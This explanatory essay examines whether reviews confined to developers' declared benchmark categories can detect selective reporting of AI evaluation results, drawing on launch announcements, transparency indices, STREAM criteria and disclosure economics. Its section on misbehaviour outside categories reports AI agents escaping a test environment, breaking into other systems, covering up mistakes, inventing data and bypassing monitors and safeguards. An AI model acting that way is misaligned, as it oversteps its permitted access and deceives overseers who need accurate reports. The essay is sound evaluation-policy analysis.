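# Whether reviews limited to declared benchmark categories can detect selective reporting by AI developers

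## What declared benchmark categories are and how selective reporting works

In AI evaluation, selective reporting means publishing some test results and withholding others because of what they show. Companies that build AI models run many more tests than they publish. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, call the results in launch announcements a curated subset, unlikely to reflect everything a company runs internally. Most outside reviewers start from the published results and check them within the types of evidence the developer has named. It is an open question whether these checks can reveal that the developer left out unfavourable results.

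### Benchmarks, evaluation runs and cards

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of programming ability until early 2026, consists of 500 problems taken from real issues in open-source Python software. The model receives a description of the issue and the unfixed code, and has to write a fix. Automated tests that the model cannot see then run on the new code, and the model solves the problem only if the code passes every test. The score is the share of problems solved.

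An evaluation run tests one version of a model on a benchmark under particular settings, such as the wording of the prompt, the number of attempts, and how long the model may reason before it answers. Different settings can give the same model a different score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people use the words "benchmark" and "evaluation" differently. Some say "benchmark" for the set of tasks and "evaluation" for the whole activity of testing. The simplest way to count evaluations is to treat one benchmark, run on one model through to a final score, as one evaluation. This excludes trial runs. NAAIMES, the paper's publisher, is a network of nine countries and the European Union that works on the measurement of advanced AI. It advises evaluators to begin with small runs that catch faults in the set-up, so a developer's logs will contain many scores that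 nobody meant to publish.

A model card is a short, structured document in which a developer describes a model's intended uses, training and test results. A system card is usually longer and covers the capability and safety evaluations of a released model. Model cards, system cards, launch posts and stated methods make up the declared record, which is everything the developer has put before a reviewer.

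A declared category is a type of evidence, such as coding, refusals of harmful requests or biological risk, that a developer or reporting standard has named in advance as the scope of a report or review. Companies do not share one list of categories. Baack and colleagues had to build their own scheme of eight broad groups and 22 narrower ones to sort the 231 benchmarks in their collection of 2025 announcements, because companies attached different abilities to the same benchmark. Naming a category also does not determine how much evidence a developer reports in it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists recent releases in which BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, was the only bias benchmark (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) or one of two (Claude Opus 4.6). The category looks covered to a reader who sees a score under the bias heading.

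Reviewers who limit themselves to declared categories accept the declared scope and check whether the evidence within it is sound. This limit can arise unintentionally. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) took the frontier part of its sample from the headline tables of five developers' release reports, on the reasoning that a test several developers chose independently must be important. This is a sensible way to find important benchmarks, but it would miss one that all five had run and none had reported. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) warn that even technically rigorous evaluations can mislead when developers report them selectively, and they want auditors to state the scope of their work openly.

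### The forms of selective reporting

A developer can report selectively at any level, from a whole category down to a single setting. The crudest way is to omit a category. Suppose a developer tests how persuasive a model is, gets alarmingly high results, and publishes a system card with no section on persuasion. Readers of the card cannot tell whether the developer ran the test.

Omitting one benchmark within a category is subtler, because the category still appears. Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* pointed out in July 2024 that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o included only six of the ten standard benchmarks Anthropic had used to launch Claude 3, and that this selection differed from the one OpenAI had used for GPT-4. Chan suspected that GPT-4o did worse than Claude 3 Opus on the other four, but did not provide the missing scores.

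The same announcement shows how a developer can choose favourable settings. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam of about 16,000 questions in 57 subjects. OpenAI reported a score of 88.7% for GPT-4o when prompted to reason step by step. With the method used for the rival models, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. Claude 3 Opus scored 86.8%, so the choice of method widened GPT-4o's lead from 0.4 points to 1.9. OpenAI's caption disclosed the step-by-step prompting for GPT-4o, but Chan objected that it obscured the fact that the other models were tested without it.

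Tuning the settings can be legitimate, since a badly worded prompt can hide what a model can do. It becomes a problem when developers choose the settings, or a convenient subset of the questions, after seeing how each choice affects the score they will report. NAAIMES therefore tells evaluators to tune on one part of the questions, take the final score from a part they have not looked at, and record which settings they tried and discarded.

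Developers can also select among models. A team may train several versions, score each in private and publish only the best score. The versions it neither releases nor reports are hidden variants. A team may also use different versions for different benchmarks and report the scores in one table. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recounts an interview in which Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, admitted that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" because the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Each number in such a table may be accurate, but readers would be wrong to assume that they all came from one model.

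Finally, a developer can publish no benchmark results for a model. Of the 139 releases that Baack and colleagues examined, 27 highlighted no benchmarks in the announcement, though some of those may well have had results in model cards, which the study excluded. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that, of twelve organisations that India's national AI programme supports, only Sarvam AI had published results across several domains. It cautioned that a lack of public results does not establish a lack of capability.

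These practices predate today's large developers, and by 2024 machine-learning researchers had names for most of them, some adapted from psychology's long debate about questionable research practices. The "file drawer" meant leaving negative results unreported. "Benchmark hacking" meant choosing easier benchmarks, "subset hacking" meant cutting a benchmark down until one's own model won, and "runtime hacking" meant choosing the best inference settings after the fact. Critics who used these terms thought a team could plausibly drift into easier benchmarks by accident, but not into subset hacking or the file drawer. How common such selection is among AI developers remains unsettled. *GardenBench* (2026) describes selective publication as frequent, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found no statistically significant sign of gaming or strategic reporting.

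### Forty evaluations and twelve results

In a hypothetical case, a developer runs 40 evaluations on a new model, five in each of eight categories. It declares five of the categories and publishes 12 results.

| Category | Declared | Evaluations run | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Yes | 5 | 4 |
| Mathematics | Yes | 5 | 3 |
| General knowledge | Yes | 5 | 3 |
| Refusals | Yes | 5 | 1 |
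| Biological risk | Yes | 5 | 1 |
| Cyberattack | No | 5 | 0 |
| Persuasion | No | 5 | 0 |
| Deception | No | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 5 of 8 | 40 | 12 |

A reviewer of the declared record sees five category names, 12 scores and whatever the developer has written about its methods. They cannot see the column of evaluations run or the last three categories. Of the 28 unpublished results, 13 fall inside the declared categories and 15 outside them.

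A reviewer with access to the model can still rerun the 12 evaluations, inspect the questions, check the automated grading and assess whether the single refusals benchmark is any good, but all 12 scores may pass every check. Such work is scarce. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) gathered 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark from the public record, and 98.2% of them had a result from only one party.

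A second developer could run only those 12 evaluations, publish all the results, and have an identical declared record. A reviewer who works from the record alone must reach the same verdict on both developers, although the first withheld 28 results and the second withheld none. A pattern in the 12 scores could at most make concealment more likely, and only to the extent that the pattern is more common among developers who conceal results than among those who don't. To determine whether a developer withheld results, the reviewer needs information from outside the record.

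### Three findings that need different evidence

An accusation of selective reporting bundles together three findings, and each needs more evidence than the one before:

1. A result is missing: the developer obtained it and left it out of the record.
2. The missing result is unfavourable.
3. The developer withheld it because it is unfavourable.

Suppose a developer publishes one refusals result, and a former employee tells the reviewer that the developer ran five refusals evaluations. The reviewer now knows that four results are missing, but not what they were. To judge whether they were unfavourable, the reviewer needs the scores and needs to know whether high or low scores are bad for the developer. A low score is bad on a refusals test, whereas a high score is bad on a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. To establish motive, the reviewer also needs evidence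 of whether the developer would have published the results if they had been better. The scores themselves cannot show this, but dated messages could help, as could a publication rule that the developer applied to good and bad scores alike.

Chan's complaint about GPT-4o does not establish the first finding. The announcement included six of ten benchmarks, but the absence of the other four does not show that OpenAI had results for them.

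Medical researchers have also studied selective reporting in clinical trials. *ROB-ME* (Page, Sterne and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for judging how much missing evidence may have biased a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies. It gives the hypothetical example of a trial in which steroid injections for shoulder pain improve strength but make no difference to pain. The investigators might publish only the strength result. *ROB-ME* asks reviewers to consider why a result is missing before they call it suspicious. Suspicion is reasonable when investigators planned to measure an outcome but report nothing on it and don't explain why. But a result can also be missing for reasons unrelated to what it was, such as a faulty instrument, the end of funding or an appendix that someone forgot to upload.

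They also separate "known unknowns", results missing from studies the reviewer has identified, from "unknown unknowns", results whose existence the reviewer can only guess at. The former employee's tip made the four refusals results known unknowns, but the 15 results on cyberattack, persuasion and deception are still unknown unknowns.

### Innocent reasons for an omission

The reason for an omission affects what a reader can infer about the missing results. If the developer in the example had dropped 28 of its 40 results at random, the remaining 12 would be a small but fair sample. If it chose which results to drop by looking at the scores, the 12 are the more flattering ones, and a reader should expect the rest to be worse. Proof that the developer hid one result because of what it showed is therefore evidence about the other 27, while a result left out for an unrelated reason is very little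 evidence about them.

Cost is the most ordinary of the innocent reasons. Evaluations use computing power and staff time, and NAAIMES treats the trade-off between thoroughness and expense as a normal part of designing them. Cost better explains why a developer never ran an evaluation than why it ran one and didn't publish the results. Still, a quick internal test may need repeated trials and human checks of the automated grading before it is fit to publish, and a developer may decide the work is not worth it.

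A broken test is a stronger reason to stop reporting a benchmark, but it is harder to judge. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers had examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found that 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the problem description that could make a correct solution fail. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested, including its own, could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem text for some tasks, a sign that the models had seen those tasks in training. Scores could therefore be too low because of faulty tests or too high because of prior exposure.

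OpenAI published its analysis, urged other developers to drop the benchmark too and recommended a replacement, which lets outsiders judge the reason for themselves. A developer that quietly dropped the same benchmark after a poor score could give the same reason later, and the faults would be just as real. An omission can therefore have both a valid explanation and a bad motive. Developers also have more reason to look for faults in benchmarks on which they score poorly.

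The third reason is security, which applies mostly to hazardous subjects. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which covers prompts that get round a model's safeguards, notes that publishing the exact prompts can make misuse easier. Publishing them can also spoil the benchmark, since developers may train on them. The paper proposes publishing aggregate results and giving authorised reviewers controlled access to the details. Under that approach, security justifies keeping the prompts private but gives a developer much less reason to withhold the overall score.

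### Where to look for what is missing

People who want to catch selective reporting disagree about where to get the missing information. Some believe that reviewing the declared categories carefully, using common standards, will expose the omissions that matter. Advocates of preregistration want developers to record which evaluations they will run, and how they will score them, before anyone knows the results, so that a reviewer can compare the plan with what the developer published. Supporters of behavioural audits want outsiders to look for problems in how a model behaves, without a fixed list of benchmarks and regardless of what the developer chose to report.

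## How developers choose which evaluations to publish

Developers rarely explain why they publish some evaluations and not others, so outsiders mostly have to study these choices through the published results. Baack and colleagues did this for 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. They selected the developers based on their models' standing on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers, and their place in a Stanford University list of notable models. The 11 include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, four Chinese companies and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI.

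### Benchmarks in launch announcements

For each release, the researchers read the main announcement, usually a press release or blog post, and manually recorded every benchmark it named. They treated different ways of scoring the same test as one benchmark. They also counted the different sizes of a model as one release, because some developers publish many more sizes than others. Of the 231 benchmarks they recorded, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. The most frequent benchmark, a set of problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of announcements, and the fifteenth most frequent appeared in 16%.

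Developers also put the same benchmark under different headings. LiveCodeBench was designed to test programming, but only 53.7% of announcements presented it as a coding benchmark. Others listed it under reasoning or agentic ability, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence" between releases. A reviewer who accepts a developer's headings may therefore find the same benchmark under coding in one release and under reasoning in the next.

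Such variety makes it easy for developers to choose benchmarks by score, but the figures don't establish that any developer looked at its scores before choosing. The variety has other explanations. About 28% of the benchmarks came out in 2025, so some had only a few months in which to appear in a second announcement. The sample also includes models that generate images, audio and video, which need different tests from a model that only writes text.

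The researchers left out model cards, technical documentation and research papers because they were studying how companies advertise their models to the public. A benchmark missing from an announcement may therefore appear in a model card published the same day. The 38.5% figure describes what developers highlight and can't be used to work out how much they withhold. The exclusion matters most for safety results, which developers tend to put in model cards and system cards. A smaller weakness is that only one author sorted the benchmarks by the ability they test, although the others reviewed the sorting. This could affect the counts for each ability, but not the 63.2% and 38.5% figures, which depend only on the benchmarks' names.

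### Published safety results

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, searched more widely for safety results. In October 2026 it reported on 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express, it could match a published safety result to 31 of them, or 3.6%. For nine of those releases, or 1.1% of the total, the result was available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 releases. The remaining 13 presumably had some statement about safety but no result.

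The researchers gathered 741 models intended for products and 116 research models, and searched each model's cards, release notes and technical reports for evaluation results. According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), they accepted a number or a substantive conclusion about harmful output, resistance to attempts to get round safeguards, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A general claim that a company had evaluated the model did not count. They also did not extend a flagship model's result to its other sizes, so a flagship with published results and nine smaller versions without them would count as one disclosure and nine gaps. The companies name and divide their models differently, so SemiAnalysis warned readers not to treat the percentages as a safety ranking.

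The count measures disclosure because the researchers could search only public documents, so they couldn't distinguish a company that kept its test results private from one that never ran a test. Two facts suggest that some private testing took place. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* notes that China requires companies to test consumer-facing AI products before deployment. DeepSeek, one of the nine companies, says in its public documentation that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks. Neither fact establishes that any particular model among the 813 was tested, or that the tests covered dangerous capabilities.

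Some writers nevertheless treat missing documents as evidence of missing tests. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* concludes that Chinese companies do not test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, and gives the example that DeepSeek did no documented safety testing before it released the weights of its v3.2 model. That conclusion may be true, but a company that kept its tests secret would also leave no public documentation. SemiAnalysis itself made the narrower finding that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyberattack, biological and loss-of-control risks.

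SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for US developers, so its count cannot show that Chinese companies disclose less than US ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or cards for some major launches, but nobody has counted every size and minor release of their models since 2021 by the same rules. Such a count would probably find many gaps too.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a smaller comparison that covers both countries, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their flagship models. Two team members scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time, and the companies could contest the scores. Twelve companies disclosed evaluations of their models' capabilities, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated risks before release and reported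 the results at release. A company fails the risk indicator if it skipped the tests, kept the results private or published them late.

Nine of the 13 companies published a list of the risks they had considered. At least five of them must therefore have named risks without reporting results on them at launch. A reviewer could notice that gap from the declared record alone, because the companies had named the categories, but the gap would not show whether they had results to report. The published evaluations were also hard for outsiders to repeat, because only two companies released the code and prompts for their capability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests.

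The average score on the Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but the fall is poor evidence that companies became more secretive about evaluations. Most of the 100 indicators cover other matters, such as training data, energy use and terms of service. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that the team had also replaced many indicators, added companies and made several requirements stricter. Seven companies submitted their own reports, down from 14 the year before, and the team had to compile the other six. The 2025 edition was apparently still the latest in October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) said the Index was in its third edition and urged care in interpreting the fall.

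### Llama 4 and FrontierMath

Surveys like these give little insight into a developer's reasons. Two disputed results offer more, because people who were involved later talked about them.

Before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025, Meta privately tested 27 variants on LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena. At the launch, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417, achieved by what its announcement called an experimental chat version of Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models. The version of Maverick that the public could download was different and ranked far lower when LMArena tested it. LMArena tightened its rules and said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customised to please human voters. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained the models on test questions.

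After leaving Meta, LeCun admitted that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. According to *The Benchmark Trap*, he said that the aim was to get better results, which is unusually direct evidence of motive. But this is one former executive's summary, and the internal scores that would show how much Meta gained from the practice are not public. LMArena obtained an unfavourable score for the downloadable Maverick, but it is not public whether Meta had tested that version on the leaderboard before launch, so outsiders cannot be sure that Meta had the result and left it out.

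The second case concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned from expert mathematicians. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of them, when no other model had passed 2%. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark to be created, and the two organisations had agreed to keep their partnership secret until OpenAI unveiled o3. *The Benchmark Trap* adds that OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train the model on the problems.

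Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, admitted in January 2025 that the group should have been more open, especially with the mathematicians who had written the problems. He said Epoch AI's contract had prevented it from disclosing its partnership with OpenAI earlier. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, but Besiroglu said Epoch AI kept a separate set to check whether a model had really learned to solve them. Elliot Glazer, its lead mathematician, believed o3's score was genuine but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it before running its own test.

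Epoch AI tested the publicly released o3 in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had reported in December. Both figures could be accurate, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version of o3 with far more computing power per problem, and Epoch AI used a newer edition of the benchmark. OpenAI said it had since optimised o3 for speed and everyday use. Its December chart had also shown a lower score, close to Epoch AI's, beneath the headline figure, so a careful reader could have found it, although most people remembered the 25%.

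*The Benchmark Trap* treats the deal as incompatible with trustworthy benchmarking. Because the deal was secret, readers didn't know that the company reporting the score had paid for the test and seen most of its answers, which was a good reason to be cautious. But failing to disclose a sponsor is different from failing to disclose a result, and the episode does not establish that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems or withheld a worse score.

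### Misbehaviour that fits no category

A benchmark score covers only what someone chose to measure, and AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can do other things during a test. In July 2026 OpenAI admitted that two of its models had escaped from a testing environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, as the Council on Foreign Relations recounts in *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models, It's About Compute*. OpenAI could have reported the test score accurately without mentioning the break-in.

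In that case, the incident had a victim outside OpenAI, and Hugging Face was itself investigating the intrusion. An incident that stays within a developer's systems has no outside victim to report it. Even an outside victim may learn of an incident late. Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal in June 2026 and that the government did not learn of it until September.

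On 16 September 2026, OpenAI said it would begin to investigate and report cases in which its models acted against human intentions. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI had disclosed six cases before the end of the month. The models had covered up mistakes, invented data and moved files onto the open internet, all without permission. Fortune reports that the total had risen to 19 by mid-October, with most of the cases dating from May or June.

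Mother Jones relayed an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their advanced models had bypassed monitors and safeguards. Axios's sources said that most of the results were not public and that the incidents were not known to have caused tangible harm.

Dividing the 19 disclosed cases by this larger number would not give a disclosure rate. The larger number comes from unnamed sources and covers two companies, while the disclosed cases are all OpenAI's. It also includes behaviour that the companies deliberately provoke in safety tests, where a model getting past a safeguard may be the kind of failure the test was designed to find. Some incidents under investigation may turn out to be duplicates or false alarms.

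If the report is right, a large body of evidence exists but is missing from the public record. Much of that evidence is unfavourable because it shows that safeguards failed, and a reviewer can recognise this without a score. The reason for withholding it remains unknown. A developer might wait until it understands an incident, avoid describing a weakness that it has not fixed, or want to prevent embarrassment. In any of these cases, a reviewer who checked only the declared benchmark scores would have no reason to ask for the incident logs.

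### Motives on record and motives inferred

Writers on the subject usually suggest five motives for leaving a result out: marketing, rivalry, legal exposure, cost and hazard. The first three give a developer reason to look at a score before deciding whether to publish it. Cost can rule out a whole evaluation whatever the score would have been. Hazard may lead a developer to withhold all the details of its biological tests, whatever they show, or only the results that reveal a dangerous ability.

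The evidence that marketing drives these choices is mostly inferential. Wan and colleagues argue that companies publish capability results because high scores help sell their products, which would explain why 12 companies disclosed capability evaluations and only four reported risk evaluations at release. Another possible explanation is that many capability benchmarks are ready to run, whereas risk evaluations often need specialists and new methods. Baack and colleagues likewise interpret the choice of benchmarks as a way for developers to tell a story about progress and their place in the market, but their data come from the announcements, not from the people who wrote them. LeCun's account is stronger evidence because he worked at the company.

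Developers sometimes publish unflattering results. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek, in its own technical papers, gave its model a jailbreaking rate up to three times higher than those of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. Jailbreaking means getting a model to ignore its safeguards. DeepSeek said that a separate risk-control system had solved the problem, but Lingua Sinica's testers still obtained dangerous instructions on DeepSeek's website. Developers may find it easier to publish a bad result when they can also announce a remedy.

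Rivalry is harder to separate from marketing, because how good a score looks depends partly on competitors' scores. A developer might drop a benchmark on which its model had improved if a competitor had improved more. Chan suspected this kind of omission in the GPT-4o announcement. Competition can also encourage disclosure. Wan and colleagues noticed that all five companies in their Index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, ranked in the middle. They conjectured that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one.

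Legal exposure is the least supported explanation for why developers withhold results. Wan and colleagues suggest that publishing risk results could make lawsuits more likely, since customers harmed by a model could cite a danger its developer had known about. This is plausible, but they cite no company that gave it as a reason for withholding a result. Anthropic and OpenAI, both obvious targets for lawsuits, still reported risk evaluations at release, which suggests that the threat of litigation does not prevent publication altogether, though it may affect which risk results they include.

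One company that declined to take part in the Index said its team was too busy to prepare a report. This explains why it did not answer a questionnaire with 100 indicators, but not why a developer would leave out a score that it already had. Another company said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and a third thought this kind of transparency inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses. IBM also sells mainly to businesses and scored 95 out of 100, so that business model does not by itself prevent disclosure.

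The clearest public justification for withholding an evaluation is that publishing it could be hazardous. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, acknowledge that prompts and test procedures for dangerous capabilities may be too sensitive to publish. They describe Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as an example of partial disclosure. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside organisations ran their own evaluations, but key sections of the risk assessment remained redacted.

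Vishwarupe and colleagues object that developers often withhold more than the dangerous details. When a developer reports that outside testers found no serious increase in a model's ability to help with weapons, it almost never publishes the test protocol or its reason for choosing the threshold. They argue that the most consequential claims are therefore the hardest to check. Their ranking is a qualitative judgement, not a count of documents. Safety concerns could also explain part of the pattern, since the most consequential tests often involve the most dangerous information. But those concerns are a weaker reason for withholding the rationale for a threshold, which a developer can often explain without revealing the prompts.

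Reviewers can document a company's stated reason for withholding a result and still be uncertain of its actual motive. For example, a developer might cite security when it withholds a test showing that its model gives useful advice on making a pathogen. Publishing the result might help an attacker, but it could also hurt sales, help a rival or prompt a lawsuit, and the developer would omit the same result whichever of these concerns motivated it.

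## The case for reviewing declared categories

Reviewers can seldom establish why a developer withheld a result, but supporters of fixed categories argue that reviewers often don't need to know. If a standard requires every system card to cover biological risk, a card with no biological section is incomplete whatever the developer's motive, and any reader can notice the gap and ask about it. A shared list also makes developers' results comparable, and outsiders can rerun the tests on it.

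### Required categories and visible gaps

The developer that ran 40 evaluations in eight categories declared only five of the categories. Under a standard that required all eight, its system card would have blank sections for cyberattack, persuasion and deception. A reviewer still could not tell that the developer had 15 unpublished results in those categories, but would know to ask about them. The standard would help less within the declared categories. The developer ran five refusals evaluations and published one, which would be enough to fill that section. The standard would expose the other four only if it named particular benchmarks or required the developer to list every evaluation it ran.

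A category has this effect only if it is compulsory. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models that anyone can download and run. The site's template for model cards includes sections on risks and limitations but leaves them optional. Almost every model (99.6%) had a card, but only 75.2% had safety-specific fields, and these often held no more than a general warning that the model might produce harmful content. More popular models did not have fuller documentation. Because the fields are optional and 124 of the 500 models lack them, a reader can infer almost nothing from their absence.

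### STREAM and the chemical and biological tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter standard for one category, benchmarks of chemical and biological risk. Its 28 criteria, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, are in six groups. They cover the threat a test is meant to represent, how its makers built and graded it, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, the scores, the human or other baseline for comparison, and the developer's interpretation. A reviewer awards a full point, half a point or nothing for each criterion.

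Several criteria correspond to known forms of selective reporting. A developer that used only some of a benchmark's questions must say how many and, for full credit, explain how it chose them. It must also say which version of the model it tested and whether it released that version, which would have exposed the switch in Meta's Llama 4 launch. Full credit also requires reporting the number of runs and whether the developer set its threshold for concern before or after running the test.

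One criterion requires a developer either to publish results from substantially different test conditions, such as weaker safeguards or extra tools, or to state that it did no such testing. A developer that ran those tests and disliked the results must publish them, lie or lose the point. McCaslin and colleagues think that routine reporting of this kind may discourage cherry-picking. They also let a developer leave out hazardous details without penalty only if it has given them to an independent party that vouches for them in the report, so it cannot use security as a blanket excuse.

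*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the criteria to three reports that predate the standard and were among the most detailed of spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report. The other seven, which include giving an example question and stating what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion, were met by none. Individual evaluations met far fewer criteria. The best-documented evaluation in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 20 for OpenAI's best and 11 of 23 for Anthropic's.

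The review also found that Google had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, which made its scores hard to interpret. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from public papers. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is rough because the experts took a harder version of the test than the model did. Still, by using a checklist, the reviewers noticed the missing comparison and found that it was unfavourable, since a high score on these tests is a sign of danger. The review does not establish why Google left it out.

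The virology test in the o3 report is a second example. OpenAI used a format in which the model picks one answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must pick every correct answer. When SecureBio ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the tie had hidden an improvement in a hazardous ability. OpenAI had disclosed its format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report, so this isn't evidence of bad faith.

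However, STREAM has a large gap because reviewers apply it only to the evaluations in a report, and none of its 28 criteria requires a list of every evaluation the developer ran. A developer with five biological results could publish the most reassuring one, document it perfectly and earn full marks, and the report might contain no sign of the other four.

### Defending the choice of categories

A developer that helps choose the categories can avoid those in which its model does badly. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that a good result on a safety test is reassuring only if certain assumptions hold, and that regulators should require developers to publish those assumptions and justify them to outside experts. Under their proposal, a developer would have to defend its choice of categories.

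Barnett and Thiergart name three assumptions for a model that already exists: that the developer has considered every route by which the model could cause serious harm, that a model that fails the simplified task in the test would also fail the dangerous task it stands for, and that the testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. They list seven more for developers that use today's tests to predict the dangers of future models, such as the assumption that warning signs will appear early enough for someone to act on them.

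The assumption about routes to harm is the most relevant to selective reporting. A developer that had dropped persuasion from its system card would have to convince experts that persuasion was not a route to serious harm, or else test for it. To check the assumption about full abilities, experts would ask how many ways the testers had prompted the model, which would lead them to ask about runs that the report does not mention. Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators halt development if the developer supplies no list of assumptions or the experts find its justifications inadequate.

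Such a severe penalty would be hard to apply only to developers that report selectively. Barnett and Thiergart themselves think that nobody can yet justify many of the assumptions, particularly for models that might cause harm by acting autonomously. A regulator that applied the rule strictly could therefore stop honest developers too. The rule also covers assumptions, not scores, so a developer could defend its categories convincingly and still publish only the best of five results in each.

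### When silence is bad news

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out how much a buyer should infer from a seller's silence. In their models, sellers know the quality of their product and can prove it at no cost. They may stay silent but cannot lie.

Suppose that a model's quality is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and that readers know the developer has measured it. If readers assumed that a silent developer's model had average quality, 0.5, every developer with a better result would publish. Only developers below 0.5 would then stay silent, and their average is 0.25, so those between 0.25 and 0.5 would publish too. The reasoning repeats until only a developer with the worst possible result has nothing to gain from publishing. Readers can therefore assume that a silent developer has the worst possible result, and no regulator has to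 force anyone to disclose.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this argument fails if the seller may have nothing to disclose. Let p be the probability that the developer holds a result, and assume that a developer without one cannot prove it. Some silent developers never ran the test, and their average quality is 0.5. Others ran it and got a result below some cut-off t, and their average is t/2. Readers cannot tell them apart, so they assign every silent developer the weighted average:

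[(1 − p) × ½ + p × t × t/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × t]

A developer whose result is exactly t does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so t must equal this average. Solving for t gives t = s/(1 + s), where s = √(1 − p). Developers hide results below t and publish those above it. In this example, s is also the share of all developers that stay silent, and 1 − s is the share of silent developers that are hiding a result.

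| Probability that the developer holds a result (p) | Cut-off below which it hides the result (t) | Developers that stay silent | Silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When half of developers have a result, those that do can safely hide the worst 41% of results, and a reader who accused a developer that reported no result of hiding one would be right about three times in ten. When 99% have a result, they can safely hide only the worst 9%, and the accusation would be right nine times in ten.

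A list of categories does not by itself change p. If a standard requires developers to report any biological tests they have run, a developer with an alarming result can stay silent and look like one that never ran any. For the same reason, readers can infer little from the 813 Chinese releases for which SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure. Requiring every developer to run the test pushes p towards 1, which makes silence strong evidence of a bad result. This effect comes from the testing requirement, and the list only specifies what to test. STREAM's requirement to state whether certain tests took place is a weaker substitute because it depends on developers answering truthfully.

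The model also favors disclosure by assuming that publishing is free, that readers know p, and that the developer has only one result. A real developer could run a mandatory test 20 times under different settings and submit the best score. That would follow the rule but still be selective reporting, so a testing mandate also has to fix the settings and the number of attempts.

### Comparing scores from different reporters

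Readers can compare developers only if they know what each score measures, but scores are scattered across leaderboards, papers and company blogs in incompatible formats. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common format and a public database, which held more than 200,000 results by May 2026. Each record identifies the model, the settings, the scoring method and whether the developer or someone else ran the evaluation. Contributors may omit unknown settings, but the record then shows that they are missing.

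When two parties report different scores for the same model, the database keeps both. The maintainers handle errors through visible corrections and retractions, so nobody can quietly replace a record after it is accepted. A developer therefore cannot remove an embarrassing score once someone has submitted it, but it is not required to submit its own scores.

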